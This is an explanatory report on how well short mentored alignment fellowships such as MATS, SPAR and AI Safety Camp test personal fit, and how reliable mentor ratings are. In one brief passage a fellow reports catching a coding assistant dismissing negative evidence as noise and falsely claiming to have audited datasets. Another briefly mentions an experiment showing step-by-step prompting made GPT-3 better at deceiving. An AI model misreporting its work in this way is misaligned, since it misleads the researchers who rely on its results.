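# Short mentored alignment research fellowships as tests of personal fit

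## What are these fellowships, and what does it mean to test fit?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Alignment research fellowships are short programs in which people who are mostly new to the field carry out a research project under a more experienced researcher, called a mentor. They last from ten weeks to about five months. The best known is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs full time in Berkeley and London. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and AI Safety Camp are part time and online. Programs call the people they admit scholars, mentees, participants or fellows; this report calls them all fellows. Many fellows join partly to find out whether alignment research suits them, and SPAR recruits on that basis, inviting applicants to build research skills and "learn whether this path is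 right for you".

Suppose a software engineer, four years out of university, has three options for the coming year. She can stay at her company, where she is likely to be promoted, take up a PhD place in machine learning, or try a first alignment project, perhaps in interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. She has read a good deal about alignment but has never done any. She cannot learn from reading whether she would find a question worth asking, or how she would react when an experiment came out ambiguous for the third week running. She would find out eventually in a PhD, but it would take a long time. *Can/should we define quick tests of personal skill*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that degrees in general have this problem, because by the time students reach the work that really tests them, it is late to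 change course. In a fellowship, she would spend a few months doing the actual work alongside someone who has done it before. She could then go back to the job or the PhD, if the company and the university were willing to wait.

### The main formats

MATS asks for 40 hours a week over 10 to 12 weeks. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows are divided into streams, each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. Staff screen applicants first. For empirical work, the screening includes tests of coding and of research taste, meaning judgment about which questions are worth pursuing, what to try first and when to stop. Mentors then rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and MATS uses both rankings to match them. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager,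 a staff member who follows the project and helps when it stalls.

At MATS, who picks the project depends on the stream. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. In a stream on agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study when people can justifiably trust an AI system, the mentor and fellow aim to choose a topic by the second week. The "megastream", a coalition of mentors, opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some before stating their preferences.

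SPAR takes up much less of a fellow's week. Its spring 2026 round ran from February to May with more than 130 projects, and it admits anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, with or without research experience. Applicants choose particular projects to apply to, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* says that mentors, not program staff, decide whom to shortlist. Mentors can be fairly junior. SPAR typically looks for people with the experience of a late PhD student or a former MATS fellow, and asks them for 2 to 10 hours a week.

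AI Safety Camp goes further in this direction. Research leads (the camp now calls them "project leads") propose a project, improve the plan with the organizers' help, choose a team and work alongside it. Someone can qualify to lead a research project by completing a year of a PhD, MATS or the camp itself. The person best placed to judge a team member may therefore have been a team member the year before. The January to April 2026 edition had 27 public projects.

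| | MATS | SPAR | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10–12 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| Hours a week | 40 | 5–20 | 10 |
| Total hours, roughly | 400–480 | 65–260 | 130 |
| Pay | $15,000 in summer 2026, plus housing and meals | None advertised | None, unless a grant allows stipends in low-income countries |
| Who picks the fellow | Staff screen, then mentors and applicants rank each other | The mentor | The research lead |
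| Who picks the project | Varies by stream | The mentor proposes, the applicant chooses where to apply | The research lead proposes, the applicant chooses where to apply |

The fellowships differ more in total hours than in length. A SPAR fellow at the bottom of the range works about 65 hours, less than two ordinary working weeks, while a MATS fellow works at least six times as much, though both can accurately list a "three-month research fellowship" on a CV. Pay also differs, and it has been rising for full-time fellowships. MATS paid fellows $15,000 for the summer of 2026 and will pay the cohort starting in January 2027 $6,400 a month.

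Several other programs are full-time. More than 200 people have gone through the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025; it lasts four months, company researchers pitch the projects, and fellows in the United States get $3,850 a week, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. OpenAI has followed with a fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Astra, in Berkeley, runs during the same months and pays $8,400 a month, and a host organization pitches the projects, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. LASR Labs, in London, pays participants £15,000 each to spend 13 weeks writing a paper in teams of three or four. ERA offers ten weeks in Cambridge and £10,000. Its staff reverse the usual order by selecting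 fellows first and then finding them a project and a mentor, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. PIBBSS brings about 20 researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety for roughly three months, and settles their projects and mentors during the interviews.

### Three questions inside the word "fit"

The term comes from career advice. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, from a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, defines personal fit as how well someone can expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field, if they work at it. An older article, 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, turns this into a ratio: the person's long-term productivity in the job, divided by the average productivity of the others who are likely to take it. Fit then acts as a multiplier:

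$$\text{total impact} = \text{average impact of the option} \times \text{personal fit}$$

The ratio is a good start, but it covers a single job and leaves out whether the person would want to keep doing it. For the engineer, personal fit has to cover three questions: how well she would do in a kind of work over years, whether she would want to go on with it, and how it compares with her alternatives on both counts. A fit test is a limited trial of the work that she does to make a better decision about whether to pursue it. A fellowship provides much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

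Success in any one research direction is strong evidence that a fellow can do alignment research, but failure in one is much weaker evidence that she can't, because she hasn't tried the others.

A fellowship most directly tests whether a research direction suits the fellow. A direction is a line of work with its own questions and methods, and the demands vary widely between directions. The mentor of the agent foundations stream at MATS describes a fellow's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Arthur Conmy, whose stream evaluates interpretability techniques, puts fast execution first, because he can steer a project more easily than he can teach someone to execute fast from scratch. A person could do well under one of these mentors and struggle under the other. Fellows can only test directions in which mentors want help. In spring 2026, SPAR had 18 projects in mechanistic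 interpretability and 7 in the philosophy of AI. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu", and applicants choose among bets that senior researchers have already made.

Testing fit involves comparing alignment research with her next best option. Suppose she turns out to be an average alignment researcher and is already among the top 30 percent of engineers. According to the older 80,000 Hours article, if that top group produces twice as much as the average engineer, her present work could be the better choice even when the average alignment researcher does up to twice as much good as the average engineer. A fellowship gives her evidence about her fit for alignment research, but not for the alternatives. She has four years of evidence about her job and almost none about the PhD. The EA Forum's *Personal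 fit* points out that fit is a matter of absolute advantage, while a group that can divide work among its members should look at comparative advantage, so someone may do more for the group in a role that suits them less well.

### Measuring, changing and certifying

Mentored alignment fellowships are meant to train participants as well as test their fit. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) ran the first round of SPAR in spring 2023, with 12 researchers and 38 participants. BASIS said that students would gain experience and test their fit, and that their results would signal who had potential for alignment research. The same project was meant to serve all three purposes, and every program since has combined them in some form. This makes good sense for a program, but it makes the results harder to interpret as a measure of fit, because the project also changes the people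 being tested.

The less serious problem is that the engineer changes during the fellowship. If her project has gone well by week twelve, she may have had the ability from the start, acquired it along the way, or relied on a mentor and a research manager where she would have got stuck alone. Whether she brought the ability or acquired it hardly matters for her own decision, because fit concerns the coming years. 80,000 Hours advises people to give more weight to how fast they are improving, compared with others of similar experience, than to their current level. But it is hard to estimate a rate of improvement from twelve weeks. A beginner's early gains probably come in easier things, such as the tools and the literature, and some of them depend on support that stops when the program ends. A fellow who arrives with years of machine learning experience may show almost no growth and still have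 better prospects.

Certifying fellows' ability does more to undermine a fellowship as a test of fit. LASR Labs offers participants a published result and "evidence that you can do research", and SPAR describes the work its fellows and mentors produce as a strong signal for future opportunities. Fellows know that employers will look at the outcome, so the engineer has a reason to choose a project that will yield a paper by the deadline over an open question that would teach her more about her own judgment. She also has a reason not to tell her mentor, who may later write her a reference, that she has come to dread the work.

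A fellowship also changes the choice it was supposed to inform, because it gives the fellow contacts and a line on her CV that are worth more in AI safety than in an ordinary software company. She may stay in the field because it is now easier to find work there, even if her opinion of her own fit hasn't changed. An observer who sees only that she stayed will conclude that she passed the test.

### When a test is worth its cost

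80,000 Hours advises people to rank their options, ask what information would most change the ranking, and look for it in the way that takes the least effort. It suggests that they test in stages and stop when their best guess stops changing. The stages are a few hours of reading, conversations with people in the field, a project of one to four weeks, and finally a commitment of 2 to 24 months. MATS is one of these longer commitments. SPAR at five hours a week takes about as much work as the short project, but spreads it over three months.

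The principle behind the ladder has an exact form. For each result the test could give, take the option that would then look best, and average its value over the results. Subtract the value of the option that looks best already:

$$\text{value of the test} = \sum_{r} P(r)\,\max_{a} E[V_a \mid r] \;-\; \max_{a} E[V_a]$$

Here *a* runs over the options, *r* over the possible results, and *V* is what an option turns out to be worth. If the same option is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing. The test is worth taking only if some possible result would change the decision and the expected gain exceeds what the person gives up to take it. An engineer who would enter alignment research whatever happened in the twelve weeks gains nothing from the fellowship as a test, though she may still want the training, the stipend and the CV line.

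Suppose, using invented figures, that ten more years in her present career are worth 10. The same years in alignment research would be worth 20 if the work suits her, which she thinks is 30 percent likely, and 4 if it doesn't. Switching is then worth 8.8 on average, so without more information she should stay in her job. Now suppose that a fellowship goes well for 80 percent of the people who suit the work and 30 percent of those who don't. A good result would raise her chance of suiting it to 53 percent and the value of switching to about 12.5, so she would switch. After a bad result she would go back to her job. Taking the fellowship and then choosing this way is worth about 11.1 on average, which is 1.1 more than staying. She gives up about 0.25 by spending three months of the ten years on the fellowship, plus whatever she loses if the promotion goes to somebody else, so it is probably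 worth taking.

Suppose the test were noisier, so that it went well for 60 percent of the people who suit the work and 50 percent of those who do not. A good result would then raise the chance that she suits the work only to 34 percent, and she would need more than 37.5 percent for switching to be better than staying. She would return to her job whatever the result, so the fellowship would tell her something about herself but would not help her make this decision.

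## What can fellows learn about themselves in a few months?

Fellows see all of their own work, so they notice things about themselves that an application or a weekly meeting will miss. For some, this is the main benefit. In 2022 Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of fellows and mentors from AI Safety Camp, which then involved about a hundred hours of work. Before the interviews he had guessed that 35 percent of the camp's value came from signalling (giving people something to show employers and funders), 25 percent from research output and 15 percent from learning. Afterwards he guessed 35 percent for testing fit, 30 percent for signalling and 15 percent for research output. Fellows told him that the camp was too short for their most ambitious ideas, and they often valued what they had learned about themselves.

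These percentages are only Steiner's impressions, and he had second thoughts about the largest. He wrote that perhaps fellows were testing the waters "to make it easier to jump in". The camp's program coordinator replied that the weights matched the first five editions, although networking overlapped with both testing fit and signalling. For future in-person editions, the coordinator expected research output to rise to 35 percent and testing fit to fall to 15. The organizers had also decided early on not to grade fellows, because people might feel watched and start competing, so fellows had to judge for themselves how it had gone.

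### Wanting to go back to the work

The engineer will notice first whether she wants to return to the work each morning. Many newcomers to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project when they apply to work with Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor. In a comment on *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda says he expects the weekend to teach them more about whether they want to do this research than reading papers would. But everything is new over a single weekend. By the seventh week she will have cleaned data, rerun the same experiment with small changes and waited for results. How she feels about those tasks is better evidence of whether she would want to do them for years.

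Jay Bailey, a software engineer, needed longer to find out. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes his move from a MATS fellowship on language models into interpretability, which he chose because it seemed useful and within his reach. Things went well at first, since much of the work was engineering. He then did a two-week research sprint and a funded six-month project, and found the daily work "more drudgery than exciting", though he still believed in the field's goal. He struggled to put in the hours and for a while blamed his general productivity, but later realized that he had not known how to start the task.

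A fellow can easily mistake not knowing what to do next for disliking the work. *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* describes a researcher who spent two extra months trying to settle on a direction and began to dread sitting down at the desk. The dread came with indecision and embarrassment about slow progress, so it is weak evidence of how the researcher would have felt with a clear task. If the engineer starts to dread her project, a week on a well-specified task would help her tell whether she dislikes the work or lacks direction.

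A fellow who loves her twelve weeks may love the company or the practical support rather than the research. Boyd Kane's *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026) describes delivered lunches and dinners, staff who fixed almost any practical problem, and a campus full of people doing the same thing. He usually worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight, with breaks, and found this "surprisingly sustainable", although other fellows later told him that his hours were longer than average. A facilitator of a technical AI safety course points out in *Do not try to write your first research publication …* that weekly calls and promises to a team provide motivation that people working alone have to find for themselves.

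### Failed experiments and vague questions

Experiments start failing within the first few weeks. Kane presented his results every Thursday and sometimes found that he had spent a full day on something doomed from the start, which he calls "a little soul-crushing" and also very educational. Fellows can learn about their fit from how they react the next day. They may be curious about why the experiment failed and already have a new plan, or they may lose the rest of the week to it. One bad week means little, but after three or four failures they will see a rough pattern.

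Persisting with a project can look like resilience even when it would be better to stop. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a former software developer describes putting 453 hours into a project that began at AI Safety Camp in 2023 and ran for 10 to 12 months. The team got a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The developer still thinks they should have stopped when the camp ended and published what they had, because the extra months did not improve the results.

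It takes longer to find out how a fellow handles a vague question, because at first there are obvious things to try. Bailey found it hard to see what to do next once he had done "the obvious first thing or two", using techniques from Nanda's demonstrations. Some fellows never reach that point. Kane's team spent about 5 of its 12 weeks exploring ideas, but he believes that most teams choose a project within two weeks. A fellow can happily finish a well-defined project and still not know how she would cope with an open one.

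### Getting from an idea to a result

An engineer can easily track her speed by noting when she has an idea and when she gets a result. She will look slow in the first few weeks because she is still learning the tools. Kane, for example, had never used a GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, and he tried several setups before he found one he liked. It is fairer to compare how long similar experiments take in week three and week ten.

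How fast a fellow works also depends on their computing budget. Kane started by running experiments overnight, then realized he could use 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of 2 GPUs for eight hours, and get results sixteen times sooner for the same 16 GPU-hours. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing, and he and a teammate asked for another $3,000. An equally able fellow with less to spend would have looked much slower.

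Kane also left all his coding to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so his pace showed little about how well he could program and more about how well he could supervise. When he tried running four serious experiments at once, he could not keep track of them and all four had critical logical flaws as a result, so he settled on two. He also caught Claude dismissing negative evidence as noise and claiming to have carefully audited datasets it had barely looked at. The useful measure of speed is the time from an idea to a result that survives checking. A fellow who measures only the time to her first plot will overestimate her speed.

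### Having ideas of one's own

Several of the people Steiner interviewed left AI Safety Camp excited to work on ideas only loosely related to their projects. So a hundred hours can be enough time to come up with ideas, but not to find out whether they are good. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, explains in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. A fellow could get one or none in a twelve-week fellowship.

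In *My research process*, Nanda similarly says that people learn taste slowly, especially in choosing projects, because the feedback is slow. One of his suggestions is to predict a mentor's answers before hearing them. This could give the engineer a rough score much sooner. If she wrote down three predictions before each weekly meeting, she would have about 36 by the end and could see whether she was getting better. The score would measure agreement with one mentor, though, and she could raise it by learning that mentor's habits.

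Having no ideas in the first month or two is weak evidence that a fellow is a poor fit, because she is still learning what other people have tried. Finding that someone else is already working on her idea is, if anything, mildly encouraging. Kane avoided two dead ends because he heard over dinner that other researchers were already pursuing the same ideas, both of which he thought were good.

### Trying a second direction

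Bailey's two-week sprint would have been weak evidence by itself. His teammate had arrived with a project in mind, had thought about it for longer, and worked in an earlier time zone, so Bailey was always a day behind. But he felt the same reluctance in the six-month project, with a different collaborator. He did not feel it about evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Those problems interested him, including ones he wasn't working on, and he could see how they mattered.

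Bailey got an early clue while waiting for a project in his first fellowship, when he and another fellow tested whether prompting GPT-3 to reason step by step made it better at deceiving. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Bailey found this extremely exciting, but he doubted at the time that governments or AI companies would act on evaluations, so he moved into interpretability. He later took a job in evaluations with the UK government's AI task force. He gave his account before moving to London for that job, so his enthusiasm had not yet been tested by a long project.

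A reader asked Bailey what he meant by not being suited to interpretability. He replied that he could probably do okay with enough time and mentorship, but other people would do better work faster and be a better use of an organization's money. A few months of work can support a comparative judgment like that much better than it can support the claim that somebody could never do the work.

The fellow in *Fellowship experience* (2025) joined a summer program in automated interpretability, knowing almost nothing about it, to try out a different part of technical AI safety. Not every trial gives an answer. The developer in *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* finished a machine learning safety bootcamp without a clear understanding of their fit, and saw only in hindsight that empirical engineering had suited them better than theory.

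Steiner also heard of people who decided after AI Safety Camp that alignment research wasn't for them, and he counted this as a kind of success. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former fellow wrote that the program had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, and added, "but maybe a realization for the better?" It may have been, but feeling out of place among the people is different from being unsuited to the research, and someone who felt that way in Berkeley might do well in a university department.

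### Measuring one's own improvement

In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that fellows rated themselves out of 10 at the start and end of the program. On average, their ratings rose by 1.53 points for technical depth, 1.93 for breadth of knowledge and 1.35 for research taste. On the taste scale, a 5 meant that a fellow could tell when she was stuck but could not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant that she could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently. The average gain in taste was a little less than half the difference between those two levels.

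Some fellows' scores fell. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these fellows may have realized they had known less than they thought, or that self-ratings vary from day to day. A novelist with a PhD in symbolic AI similarly felt at the end of AI Safety Camp that he knew much less about alignment than he had thought at the start, and he took this as a sure sign that he had learned a lot. Suppose the engineer rates her taste at 5 in week one. By week ten she has improved, but she has also met people with excellent taste, and she now sees that she started at 3 and has only reached 5. Her two ratings are the same even though she has gained two points. She would get a better estimate of her progress by rating her starting point again at the end, though she may not remember it accurately.

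Day-to-day variation is a separate problem. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the error in the change between two ratings is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ points,}$$

about as large as the average gain in taste. Across the 56 fellows who filled in the final survey, these errors mostly cancel out, so the average gain is probably not just noise. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of it the fellows would have made anyway. For a single fellow the errors don't cancel, and her own gain could easily be half what it seems, or double.

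The timing of a rating matters most for fellows who are improving quickly. If one fellow climbs steadily from 3 to 6 and another from 5.5 to 6, a halfway rating would put the first at 4.5 and the second at 5.75. Yet they finish level, and the first will soon be well ahead if she keeps improving at a similar rate. Her rate of improvement is the better guide here, but it is harder to measure. If each rating has an error of one point, the error in the difference between the two fellows' gains is 2 points, not much less than the 2.5-point difference itself. Repeated records of similar tasks, such as how long she takes to reproduce a published result, would give a steadier estimate than two ratings ten weeks apart.

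### Do research placements change people's plans?

Universities have long offered students short research placements, and several studies examine whether these clarify career plans or merely confirm them. *Biomedical career enrichment programs* asked students whether they would have reached their choice of career goal in half the time. For most, the longer experience mattered for understanding how research works but did not determine their career choice. An intern in *Cultivating Native American scientists* described the effect as "more of a refinement of goals" than a change.

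Elsewhere, students' plans changed a good deal. *Underrepresented Minority High School and College Students Report STEM-Pipeline Sustaining Gains* compares students' answers before and after a summer research program at Loma Linda University. The share who intended to pursue an MD fell from 66 to 30 percent in one group of 53 and from 40 to 21 percent in another group of 38, while more students in both groups wanted a combined MD-PhD. *Impact of a senior research thesis on students' perceptions of scientific inquiry* offers weaker evidence. Biochemistry students became more interested in laboratory careers after their thesis, but the result was barely statistically significant (P = 0.0455), and students in a program that mixed biochemistry with commercial skills showed no significant change.

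Most of this movement was toward research. In *Early access to science research opportunities*, 56 percent of community college students expressed an interest in graduate school when describing how a summer program had affected their plans. *Undergraduate research experiences* summarizes earlier work and reports that the overwhelming majority of undergraduate researchers kept or increased their interest in further study. If placements mainly tested fit, a fair number of students should also move away from research. But these students had already chosen a research program, and they may have answered its exit survey favorably.

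Some survey questions can't show whether a placement changed students' plans or confirmed them. In *A structured reflective process supports student awareness of employability skills development*, at least 95 percent of students agreed that a science placement had an impact on their career goals. But the matching theme in the focus groups was "expanding or confirming career aspirations", which covers both students whose plans grew and students whose plans stayed the same. Overall, the studies give better evidence that placements confirm and refine plans than that they correct mistaken ones. A change of plan also doesn't show that the new plan suits the student better. Steiner saw the same pattern at AI Safety Camp. Fellows left more convinced, on average, that they could contribute to alignment research, but they had already been getting more involved when they applied.

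### What a few months leave out

A fellow who works hard for twelve weeks learns that she can work hard when the end is in sight. Kane says the most driven people around him are in "war mode" and lose interest in almost everything except the work. One commenter doubted that anyone could keep this up for years and worried that it would make people worse at asking whether they were working on the right thing. Another thought that people who truly enjoy all parts of research need not burn out. A fellow can't tell from three months which of them is right about her.

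A fellow also learns little about choosing a research agenda, the set of problems she would work on for years, because mentors usually propose or shape the project. The researcher in *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* tried to work out which skills to build based on the kind of research they eventually wanted to do, and got stuck. They got moving again by giving up on that approach and learning whatever skills they had the chance to learn. A fellow who has always been given a project wouldn't know whether she would get stuck in the same way.

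A fellowship also does not show what the work is like without a cohort or a stipend. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher, with funding for only nine months. AI Safety Camp chose the researcher's proposal for one of its teams, but the researcher could not raise the money to take part. By then the researcher also felt behind most young alignment researchers in mathematics, machine learning and research skill, even after months of self-study. *I'm leaving AI alignment* attributes this gap largely to a formal education that stopped at a bachelor's degree, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from a lack of fit and how much from a lack of money.

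Some former MATS fellows found out after the program what it was like to do independent research or live on short-term grants. One called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that the people they had met through MATS made a world of difference. Another, who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, had found living on short-term grants too stressful, "now that I've tried it". MATS covers its fellows' living costs, so they can finish the program without having lived on short-term grants.

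## How well can a mentor judge a fellow after three months?

When the engineer applies for a research job, the employer can't see the notes she kept on her speed and enthusiasm, and will probably ask her mentor. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They most trusted a calibrated reference from someone who had worked directly with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. A reference is calibrated if the reader knows how the referee's praise for one person compares with their praise for others. Employers depend on these references because they are short of senior staff. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations look for people who need little supervision, and a hiring mistake takes up time they don't have.

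The interviewees also said that three-month projects are often too short for a mentor to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. A short-staffed employer badly needs to know the difference. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts. It also has an interest in employers trusting its mentors, but this complaint is more credible because it counts against the three-month projects that MATS itself runs.

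Some organizations wanted to watch candidates for longer before hiring them. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. Four weeks may be enough to show whether someone can work at a particular organization, but is unlikely to show whether they can direct their own research.

Employers also proposed that each fellow leave with a standard, structured evaluation from the mentor, covering research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. They learn little from academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". The evaluation's value would depend on how well mentors can judge these qualities.

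### What the mentor gets to see

Rocket and colleagues report that fellows in the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort said their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them. Over ten weeks, that is about 20 hours, while the fellow works about 400. The mentor sees the results and hears the fellow explain them, but sees much less of how she reached them. Research managers provide some of this missing information in weekly reports. Ethan Perez, the first mentor to try this, said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

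Fellows also control some of what their mentors learn about them. Rocket, Gil and colleagues point out in MATS's retrospective on its summer 2023 cohort that mentors evaluate fellows for the next stage of the program and sometimes for outside funders, so fellows can be reluctant to reveal their problems. MATS therefore kept coaches' conversations with fellows confidential. For the next cohort, research managers began to summarize fellows' progress for mentors, with the fellows' consent. Suppose the engineer gets stuck in week six and a coach helps her out of it four days later. If their conversations are confidential, she can ask for help safely, but her mentor may see only steady progress. Her mentor can learn more if the coach shares summaries, but she then has more reason not to mention that she is stuck.

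Independence is especially hard to judge because the mentor is involved throughout. A mentor who redirects a fellow every week never finds out what she would have done by herself, and another three months wouldn't help much unless the mentor stepped back. MATS does something like this in its extension phase, where fellows continue their projects with increasing autonomy, but only 25 of the 60 fellows in summer 2023 took part. That phase gives mentors better evidence about independence, but they also meet fellows less often and so have less time to examine it.

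### What the ratings look like

At the end of the summer 2023 program, MATS asked mentors to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if it stopped, a 5 meant they were undecided, and a 1 meant stopping would be fine. The average was 8.1, and 94 percent of fellows got 7 or more.

A reader objected in the comments that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result looked more like 6 percent of fellows failing than 94 percent succeeding. MATS staff replied by citing the wording of the scale and reporting that 28 percent of fellows had received a 9 and 18 percent a 10. The reader thought this was a good result but was not persuaded by the wording, since people tend to inflate scores regardless of the labels. Companies that ask customers how likely they are to recommend a product usually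 count 9 and 10 as positive and 6 or below as negative. By that convention, 46 percent of the fellows' ratings were positive, 48 percent neutral and 6 percent negative.

A MATS mentor described giving "a bunch of 7s and 8s" to people they were excited about, and feeling bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Another mentor might give a 7 to express doubt politely, so an employer who sees only the number can't tell whether the mentor was enthusiastic.

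Mentors also rated fellows' technical skill at 7.0 on average, on a scale where 5 was an average researcher in the field, and their research taste at 7.1, where 7 meant that the fellow could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently. Taken literally, these scores mean that the typical fellow was already better than the average researcher and could work without much direction. That is hard to reconcile with what employers told MATS two years later, or with the retrospective itself, in which Rocket and colleagues write that they expect some of these fellows are unlikely to do research with enough impact to justify mentoring them.

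For the winter cohort, MATS changed the taste scale so that working independently meant an 8 instead of a 7. If mentors saw the same wording as fellows, the average should have dropped unless the new fellows were better. The average was 7.2. Perhaps the new fellows were better, but mentors may also have a number in mind for a good fellow and pay little attention to the label beside it.

Rocket and colleagues also report more concrete judgments. Halfway through the winter program, mentors said which outcomes each fellow could probably achieve within a year "if they wanted to". They thought 43 of the 56 fellows could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 9 could found a new research organization. These answers separate fellows better than a scale on which nearly everyone gets 7 or more. MATS can also check them a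 year later, although a fellow who didn't publish may not have wanted to.

### Steady averages

The largest set of mentor ratings comes from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 analyses of how the program selects fellows. The document is dated 10 May 2026, but it names no author and is not on MATS's main website. Its attribution to MATS is uncertain and is based on its contents, which draw on application records and evaluations that an outsider would not normally have. It reads like a working document, and some of its summaries disagree with its tables, which are safer to rely on. For example, one summary gives the share of fellows with an average rating of 8 or more as 25 to 35 percent, but the table gives 22 to 40 percent.

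| MATS cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating | Share at 8 or above | Variance explained by one factor | Correlation with research plan grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | 62% | not given |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | 60% | +0.23 |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | 66% | +0.11 |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 69% | +0.06 |

Each rating here averages four scores, for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (how far the fellow shares the program's aims). According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the cohort means differ by at most 0.36 points, even though MATS added some central review of applications before the 9.0 cohort. The share of fellows rated 8 or above varies more, because many ratings are close to 8.

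The average rating may have stayed near 7.3 because the cohorts were about equally good. It may also have stayed there because mentors judge fellows against others they have worked with recently, as teachers do when they grade on a curve, in which case it would barely change however good the cohort was. We can't tell which from the ratings. From a rating of 8, the engineer can learn roughly where she stands among recent fellows, but much less about whether she has reached the level that a research job requires.

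### Four scores or one?

In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, the analysis looks for the single weighted total that captures as much as possible of the variation in the four scores. If the scores had nothing to do with one another, the best total would capture 25 percent. If they always rose and fell together, it would capture all of it. In the four cohorts it captured 60 to 69 percent, with all four scores contributing about equally. If each pair of scores has the same correlation *r*, then

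$$\text{share captured} = \frac{1 + 3r}{4}$$

so the scores correlate with one another at about 0.47 to 0.59.

MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every score. The mission score is the best evidence for this. Mission alignment correlates with the general factor almost as closely as domain skill does, though there is no obvious reason why the people who care most about AI safety should also be the most skilled.

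The pattern could also reflect real general ability. Somebody who learns quickly will probably pick up both the tools and the literature, and somebody who cares about the problem may work harder and get more done. A fair mentor would then give such a fellow similar scores in all four columns. The analysis doesn't distinguish this from the halo effect, but MATS could do so by having different people score different qualities. If a code reviewer who had never met the engineer rated her skill, and a research manager rated her commitment, a correlation between the two scores could not come from one person's overall impression.

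Mentors may also be distinguishing two things. The second component accounts for 21 to 23 percent of the variance in every cohort. If the scores shared one general factor and otherwise varied independently, it would account for 10 to 13 percent, as would each of the other two remaining components. The figures would be roughly as observed if, for example, the two skill scores correlated at 0.7, the knowledge and mission scores also correlated at 0.7, and the correlations between the two pairs were 0.4. This is only a guess, and MATS warns against reading much into the second component because each cohort has about 100 fellows.

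The engineer would most like to know where she is strong and where she is weak, because that would help her choose between research directions. These scores mostly reflect the mentor's overall opinion of her. A standard reference letter with separate headings for taste, speed, communication and independence could easily have the same problem.

### Would a second judge agree?

The obvious way to check a mentor's judgment is to have a second mentor rate the same fellow's work independently. Some MATS fellows had more than one evaluation, but the analysis averages them instead of reporting how well they agreed. Other occupations provide a rough guide. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at 0.52 to 0.60. One earlier study found 0.60 for simple jobs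 and 0.48 for complex ones. Alignment research is complex, so 0.48 is a reasonable guess for the correlation between two mentors' ratings.

In that case, about half of the variation in mentors' ratings reflects differences between fellows that another judge would also see. This share is called reliability. Suppose the engineer gets 8.5 when the average is 7.3. The best guess for a second mentor's rating is

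$$7.3 + 0.48 \times (8.5 - 7.3) \approx 7.9$$

and the actual rating would fall within about a point of that two times in three. If her first mentor gave her 6.1, the best guess for the second would be 6.7. In most cohorts, the middle half of fellows lie within about a point and a half of each other. One mentor's rating can therefore separate a very strong fellow from a weak one, but says little about two people near the middle.

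MATS also has reviewers grade each fellow on different work, a research plan written during the program. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, the reviewers were former fellows, who gave up to 20 points for the threat the research addressed, 40 for the argument that it would help and 40 for the planned work. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares plan grades with mentor ratings and finds rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. With 72 to 98 fellows in each comparison, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so the apparent decline could be chance. But all three correlations are low compared with the roughly 0.48 we would expect if both measures had a reliability of 0.48 and reflected the same ability.

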